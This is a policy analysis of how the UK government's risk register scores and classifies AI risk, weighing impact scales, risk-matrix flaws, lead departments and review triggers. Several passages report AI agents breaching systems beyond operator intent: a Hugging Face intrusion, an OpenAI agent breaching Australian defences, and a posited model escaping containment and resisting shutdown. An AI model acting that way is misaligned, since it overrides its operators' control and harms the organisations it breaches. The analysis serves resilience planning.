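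A score based on such estimates reflects what one group believed about one definition. Officials can still use it if they publish who answered, the definition they were given and how widely they disagreed. Otherwise readers may think that a 4 from AI specialists rests on as much evidence as a 4 from flood records. It would help to ask both specialists and forecasters about the draft entry itself, because "30% of NHS trusts on paper for three weeks" leaves much less room for interpretation than "catastrophe".

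### From seven dimensions to one impact score

The table shows the draft entry's score on each of the seven impact dimensions. The scores for human welfare, the economy and the environment follow from the assumed harm, and the other four are invented.

| Dimension | Score | Assumed harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human welfare | 3 | Delayed treatment leads to about 100 deaths |
| Behaviour | 2 | Some patients avoid hospitals, and the public is angry with the developer |
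| Essential services | 4 | Nearly a third of NHS trusts cancel appointments for three weeks |
| Economy | 3 | Several hundred million pounds in lost work and repairs |
| Environment | 0 | None |
| Security | 1 | Police help with the investigation |
| International order | 2 | The developer is foreign, and the two governments disagree about its duties |

The seven scores average 2.1, which would make the event limited. The three highest average 3.3, which would make it moderate, and the highest alone would make it significant. The most severe consequences drive the overall score, so officials evidently do not use a simple average, but the overall score could still be 3 or 4.

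Classification affects the impact score as well as the likelihood score. If a criminal or a foreign state had directed the agents, police and intelligence agencies would have much more to do, and the scores for security and international order would probably rise.

Some AI harms do not fit these dimensions well. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe need not kill anyone, stop a service or shrink the economy. Saeri and colleagues included such harms by counting "authoritarian lock-in" as a catastrophe. The UK's dimensions do not obviously cover lock-in, and in the older NSRA guide a risk that scored 0 in several categories was unlikely to qualify.

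Officials can revise the scale, though. After COVID-19, they added a measure of the government's ability to deliver services (HM Government, 2023).

### The ceiling of the impact scale

Every event with more than 1,000 deaths scores 5. For the lower scores, the upper limit rises about fivefold from one score to the next. If that pattern continued, a 6 would start above 5,000 deaths and a 7 above 25,000. The pandemic scenario, with about 840,000 deaths, would score 9, and the death of everyone in the UK would score 11, so the top score covers what would otherwise be seven scores.

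Giving very different death tolls the same impact score matters more for AI than for most risks, because some researchers think that loss of control could end civilisation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one scenario has a 0.1% chance of killing all 67 million people in the UK, and another has a 10% chance of killing 2,000. Both score 5 for impact, but the first scores 1 for likelihood and the second 4, so the second looks far more important. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 67,000 expected deaths for the first and 200 for the second. That order would reverse only if the 0.1% estimate were more than 300 times too high, and the calculation leaves out the people who would never be born.

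Emergency planners can reasonably reply that they don't need to distinguish 5,000 casualties from human extinction. Extra hospital beds help with 5,000 casualties, but no response plan helps after everyone has died. The ceiling on impact scores is harder to defend when ministers use the scores to decide how much to spend on prevention, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the older guide describes the NSRA as a tool for "planning and prioritisation". Officials could add a score of 6 for events that kill more than 100,000 people, which would separate the pandemic from much smaller disasters. They would have to rescore some existing entries, and they still couldn't estimate the likelihood of an AI takeover well.

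### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Some of these difficulties affect any grid of likelihood and impact. In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008; summarised in Talbot 2018), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. He concluded that officials cannot allocate money well from the categories alone.

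Two invented pairs show the first two problems on the UK's scale, using expected deaths (probability multiplied by deaths) as the measure of size:

| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Position on the grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6% | 250 | 15 | Likelihood 4, impact 4 |
| B | 24% | 1,000 | 240 | Likelihood 4, impact 4 |
| C | 4% | 200 | 8 | Likelihood 3, impact 3 |
| D | 6% | 50 | 3 | Likelihood 4, impact 3 |

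A and B share a cell, although B is 16 times as large. D is above C because it has a higher likelihood and the same impact score, even though C is more than twice as large.

Cox also showed that a grid can do worse than guessing when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that more harmful events tend to be rarer. For example, a four-cell grid might count a likelihood over 50% as "high" and an impact over £50 million as "high". A 65% chance of losing £10 million and a 10% chance of losing £65 million would each be high on one scale, and so rated medium. A 40% chance of losing £35 million would be low on both scales and get the lowest rating, even though its expected loss is £14 million, against £6.5 million for each of the others.

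Negative correlations between likelihood and impact are quite common, according to the management blog Eight to Late (2009). AI is probably an example, since small errors by AI agents are frequent and a severe loss of control has never happened.

Talbot accepts that matrices have many limitations, and rightly adds that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with them. But better training would not solve Cox's problem, because C and D are in the wrong order even though both have perfectly accurate scores.

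A better defence is that a grid makes people consider impact as well as probability, and lets others see how they did so. *The risk matrix approach*, an article on writing medical guidelines, recommends a matrix for this reason. It finds that alternatives such as tables of drug effects have their own drawbacks, and uses a five-by-five grid for finer distinctions. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, on the European Food Safety Authority's method, also credits matrices with making assessments more consistent and transparent. But it cites research in which different people rated the same hazards very differently, and calls for unambiguous definitions, preferably with numbers. The UK's bands for likelihood, deaths and cost meet that standard, but officials' method of combining the seven impact scores does not.

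Critics have had little effect on practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* reports that, six years after Cox's article, researchers found little sign that public health had acted on his concerns. *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment* found that analysts still use matrices in most risk surveys, and that researchers have tested many of the proposed alternatives only in case studies or not in detail. It is reasonable to keep using matrices while there is no proven replacement, but that does not make fine distinctions between their cells any more reliable.

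Sorting risks into a few groups with a matrix is easier than ranking them. In the older NSRA guide, officials used the matrix to divide risks by colour. Red risks were likely to need their own plans, while planners could cover those of limited or moderate impact through general preparation for common consequences. Officials used their judgement for severe but less likely risks. Cox proposed a minimum standard for such sorting, which he called weak consistency. It requires every risk in the top group to be larger than every risk in the bottom group. A matrix that ranks risks poorly can still meet this standard.

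The UK government goes further in its 2026 guide, claiming that its scales allow people to "compare different threats accurately". Cox's argument counts against that claim much more than it counts against the sorting.

Under the older rule, officials would have considered a specific plan for the draft AI entry if they scored its impact as 4, but a score of 3 would have left it to general preparation, without the search for the developer. The unpublished rule for combining seven scores could therefore determine whether hospitals get that search, the only part of the plan specific to AI.

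### Other ways to record the estimate

Officials could publish a range instead of a single cell. They already do this with the lines around each dot, and the range for digital outages covers nine of the grid's 25 cells, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Allowing for a sixfold error either way would give the AI entry a likelihood range from band 2 to band 4 over two years. That would still be useful to planners because it rules out both a negligible chance and a near certainty. However, a local forum would have to choose a point within the range before comparing the risk with a flood, and would probably choose the dot in the middle.

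Confidence ratings take less work, since officials already assign them. A low rating would show readers that the AI score rests on one precedent and a few guesses. But they would not know whether the true figure is likely to be higher or lower, and a department short of money could use the low rating as an excuse to do nothing.

Several scenarios would show how the harm might vary. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from the Academy's review of the NSRA method, includes a range of scenarios and a focus on impact among its principles for good practice. Focusing on impact is especially useful for AI, because officials can estimate what happens to a hospital without its computers much better than how often agents will cause it. The drawback, as the first table shows, is that each scenario looks less likely than the whole group. Publishing the combined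 chance for the group would correct this, but would add another number to explain.

Officials could also publish a scenario with no score. The 2025 register does this for malicious drone incidents, whose matrix HM Government removed that year, and for a conventional attack on the UK mainland. Hospitals could rehearse an AI scenario published this way, and officials would not have to give a likelihood they could not defend. But the Treasury would have no way to compare the risk with others, and if the government did not explain why it withheld the score, readers could not tell whether the score was secret or unknown.

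The older guide had a method, since dropped by officials, that could be applied to AI's gradual harms. The owner of a chronic risk described its worst case as an increase over a set period, which turned a trend into something that either happens or does not. For example, an owner could estimate the chance that losses from AI-assisted fraud will double within two years. The size of the increase is arbitrary, and a harm that is already severe but stable would score low. The method would still give the chronic entry for AI a number that experts could dispute and officials could check two years later.

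## Owners, plans and review after AI is classified

A risk's class affects its score and determines which department has to plan for it, who tests the plan and when officials next review it. In autumn 2026, the UK government started preparing for an AI emergency without changing AI's class.

### What an acute entry requires

The UK government assigns every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment to a lead department, which plans for it. The Cabinet Office set this out in the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, its strategy for emergencies during this Parliament. For risks that could affect the whole of society, the Cabinet Office shares the lead and coordinates the other departments.

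If officials added the draft entry for AI agents that disrupt hospitals, a lead department would have to plan for the event, and officials would then compare the scenario with what the country can do. They keep a set of reasonable worst cases called the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, and in 2026 they assessed 23 response capabilities against them. For the first time, a separate team was assigned to challenge the findings.

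Since September 2024 officials have run a similar check on local forums, assessing how well they could handle evacuations, fuel shortages, cyber attacks, telecoms failures and the loss of drinking water, among other things. In its 2026 report on the plan's progress, the Cabinet Office says the checks helped departments find gaps between local and national planning.

Once a risk is on the register, the government can run an exercise for it. For the pandemic entry, it ran Exercise PEGASUS over three main days with the devolved governments, local forums, businesses and charities, and used the first findings in a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. An AI scenario would not get an exercise on that scale, but a lead department could run a small one for a few hospitals and their suppliers.

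### What a chronic entry requires

Chronic risks lead to policy work instead, which lets ministers act before harm occurs, according to the 2025 plan. For AI, the main published results are a chapter in the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA) and guidance on thinking about the future. The Cabinet Office also promised guidance to help local forums use the CRA, but does not mention it in the 2026 progress report. The published CRA is a version of a classified document, so officials may have a fuller assessment of AI than the public has seen.

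A department can still plan for an emergency that arises from a chronic risk, but nobody has a duty to do so, and nobody checks whether it has.

The progress report came out with the new register. It has one paragraph on AI, in a passage on longer-term challenges where officials also warn about deepfakes that spread false news. Their outlook for the coming months covers heatwaves, wildfires, El Niño and energy prices. They also list the past year's events that needed a response across government, such as storms, terrorist attacks and an outbreak of meningitis B, and none involved AI. The chronic label looked reasonable on that record, before the Hugging Face breach became public.

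### Preparing for an emergency that is not on the list

Ministers began describing AI differently over the summer, after OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each reported that agents had done things their operators did not intend. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 7 September that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not say how the money is divided between them.

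On 12 October ministers went further in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute were already working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are designed to handle. It also named loss of control over AI as a risk to essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

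A fast-moving event that needs a prepared response is an acute risk under the government's definition. The government is therefore preparing for an acute AI emergency that its public register does not list, and it does not appear to have changed that register since July. Officials may have added an AI scenario to the classified assessment, which they update several times a year, but outsiders would not know.

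The register was never a complete list, and a department can prepare for a risk that has no entry. Building the capability first is better than waiting for an entry. But officials check the country's capabilities against written worst cases, and without one for AI they cannot easily say whether the new capability should be big enough to deal with one hospital supplier or with 40 organisations in the same week. The science department's unpublished loss-of-control scenarios could supply the numbers, if they are detailed enough and the people building the capability use them.

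### The criticism of the October package

Nuala Polo works on UK public policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she pointed out that ministers had promised only to consider stronger protections, explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look at the reporting of near misses. She found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even a duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services, who are the victims.

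Polo is right about the wording. The government explained that it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators affected. That is a sensible way to write a law, but it leaves developers without new duties in the meantime.

Her point about who reports matters especially for emergency planning. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. If only victims had to report, the government would have learned about the damage, but not that OpenAI was able to stop the agents. If developers also had to report near misses, the government might have learned in May about the first unauthorised internet access, provided OpenAI's staff had recognised it as a near miss.

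### What ministers added in November

In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), sent on 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned that AI capabilities could outrun human control and wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They were also highly uncertain how far AI companies could go in using AI to build their next models.

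Burnham announced the Cabinet committee on AI the next day. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, its job is to unlock AI's opportunities as well as manage AI safely. The Budget had also provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government still put no new duty on AI developers. Burnham asked them to be transparent, and he wants governments to agree, as part of a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency, that developers should report incidents quickly. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

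The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create firmer duties, though not specifically for AI developers. It would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage IT for others. The government also planned an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover its own services.

The National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government first meant to publish it by the end of 2025, postponed it in July 2026 when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, and then missed a date in mid-November. LBC's *Schools, hospitals and councils banned from paying ransom to hackers* describes some of the plan's contents. Ministers intend to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of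 critical infrastructure, and to make medium and large businesses report ransomware attacks.

These measures may deter criminals who use AI, because they reduce the criminals' profits. They would do little about an intrusion like the one in July, in which nobody demanded a ransom.

Besides the new committee, the UK now has an AI minister, a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, the AI Security Institute and the NCSC working on AI risk. Dan Jarvis leads a programme on cyber defence across government, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. Burnham told MPs that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had, LBC reports.

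A committee chaired by the prime minister can settle disputes between departments, which no owner of a single risk can do. But it will not write a scenario or run an exercise, and the government does not appear to have named a lead department for an AI emergency. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published two weeks before Burnham's announcement, made two criticisms that also apply to AI. It complained that the country already had dozens of resilience committees, strategies and plans, most of which were not linked, and found that existing plans deal with single emergencies rather than several at once.

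### What should prompt a review

Officials need to decide in advance what would make them reconsider AI's class, because after any incident there will be a plausible reason to wait. In September, Narayan gave several, saying that all the summer's incidents arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented them.

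This is a fair reason not to treat the incidents as typical of how people use AI, but a weaker reason not to plan for another one. Narayan also told MPs that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber security standards. A hospital could therefore do everything required of it and still lose its systems because of a mistake at a developer it had never dealt with.

A real incident should prompt a review if responding to it took a step that no existing plan contains, however small the damage. The Hugging Face breach met that test because somebody had to find the company that ran the agents. In October Narayan spoke of a more recent case, in which an OpenAI agent had breached the Australian government's defences. The Australian authorities knew of no access to personal medical records. Narayan thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that somebody or something would breach British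 defences too. He did not say how severe such a breach would be, so officials could not turn his remark into a score.

**A measured capability** is harder to use as a trigger for review. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the AI Security Institute first found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Longer tasks do not necessarily mean more emergencies, so this trend would be a poor trigger by itself. Officials could instead review the class after a specific test result, such as a model leaving a secured environment, entering an outside system and continuing to run after its developer tried to stop it. The institute would be well placed to check for this because it has access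 to major American models before their release.

The institute's letter to Burnham is a different kind of evidence. Its directors gave a general judgement with considerable uncertainty, and the passages Burnham read out describe no particular event. The letter is a good reason to review AI's classification, but officials would need to do further work to turn it into a register entry.

A change in a risk's score because of AI usually means the present arrangement is working. If the owner of the water entry raises its likelihood because of AI, AI is a driver of that risk, and that change alone doesn't justify a separate entry for AI. A separate entry may be justified if several owners raise their estimates because of AI in the same year, since the emergencies might then happen together. Officials would notice this reliably only if owners reported percentages as well as bands.

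Reviews should also allow officials to downgrade or remove a risk. UK officials dropped the entry for Russian gas when the country became less dependent on it, and they could drop an AI scenario if developers could reliably contain their agents.

### Who can ask, and how often

The Cabinet Office consults outside experts but describes no way for people outside the process to demand that officials reconsider a risk's class. An MP can ask a question, as Iqbal Mohamed did about loss of control, but a minister can answer that the government keeps all its risks under review.

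The department that owns a risk should not be the only body able to reopen its classification, because a new acute entry means more work for that department. The AI Security Institute would see a dangerous capability first, and the owner of another entry might be the first to find that a plan did not fit. The chairs of the expert panels and the relevant parliamentary committees also have good reason to ask for a review. A request from any of them could require the Cabinet Office to publish a reasoned answer within, say, two months, but not to change the classification, so that the register does not change after every news story.

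The Lords committee's proposals would help here. Peers want a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience and a chief resilience officer at the highest civil service grade, according to UK Parliament's summary of the recommendations, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). They also want the prime minister to make a yearly statement to Parliament on the country's preparedness (Raj, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*, 2026). MPs could use the statement to ask why AI was still in the chronic class. The Cabinet Office first responded that the government would review the recommendations, as reported in IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*.

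A yearly statement might still be too slow for AI. The table shows how much longer the cyber tasks that AI can complete would get between reviews, at the institute's earlier and later doubling times.

| Review | Gap | Doubling every eight months | Doubling every five months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every six months | 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| Public register, January 2025 to July 2026 | 18 months | 4.8 times | 12 times |
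| CRA, July 2025 to July 2029 at the latest | 48 months | 64 times | nearly 800 times |

Nobody should expect either rate to last four years, and the tasks measure skill rather than harm. The register still does better than the CRA in this comparison. Officials can revise a single risk in the classified assessment within months, and the public saw the results after a year and a half. The CRA has had one edition, and in the 2026 progress report officials refer readers back to it. A review of AI's class every six months, with an extra one after a serious incident, would be reasonable while capabilities are growing at anything like this rate. Each time, officials could publish a page or two stating whether the class had changed and why, without rewriting the whole CRA.

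### A checklist for any classification

Six questions are enough to judge a government's classification of a risk, whichever class it chose. The table applies them to the UK's pandemic entry and to AI, as of early December 2026.

| Question | Pandemic | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns it? | A lead department, with the Cabinet Office | Several bodies and a Cabinet committee, with no lead department publicly named for an emergency |
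| What is the scenario? | Half the population falls ill, and 2.5% of those people die | None published; the science department's own register has loss-of-control scenarios |
| What is the score? | Likelihood 4, impact 5 | None published |
| Is there a response plan? | Yes, with a new strategy and a national exercise | In preparation, with nothing published |
| How does it link to other entries? | Drug resistance, a chronic risk, would add to the deaths | The CRA links it to two acute risks and five chronic ones, without estimating the size of any effect |
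| When is the next review? | No fixed date, but officials can revise it at any time | A new CRA before the end of this Parliament, possibly as late as 2029 |

A chronic risk such as job displacement needs no likelihood score or emergency plan, but it does need an owner, an early review date, and links to other risks that give some idea of its size. The UK's treatment of AI is weakest on these points, so classifying AI as a chronic risk does not justify these gaps. The lack of a scenario, score and response plan matters because ministers now describe an AI emergency they expect to have to manage.

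The Cabinet Office was due to publish new expectations for lead departments in autumn 2026, and could use them to settle who leads in an emergency that starts with an AI system. It is also reviewing how it assesses risks, including whether to use several scenarios for each risk, and will apply the lessons from 2027. An AI entry with one scenario for a known developer and another for a downloadable model would be a good test of the new method. If officials set the first review of AI's classification for spring 2027, they could publish the result before the G20 leaders meet that November.
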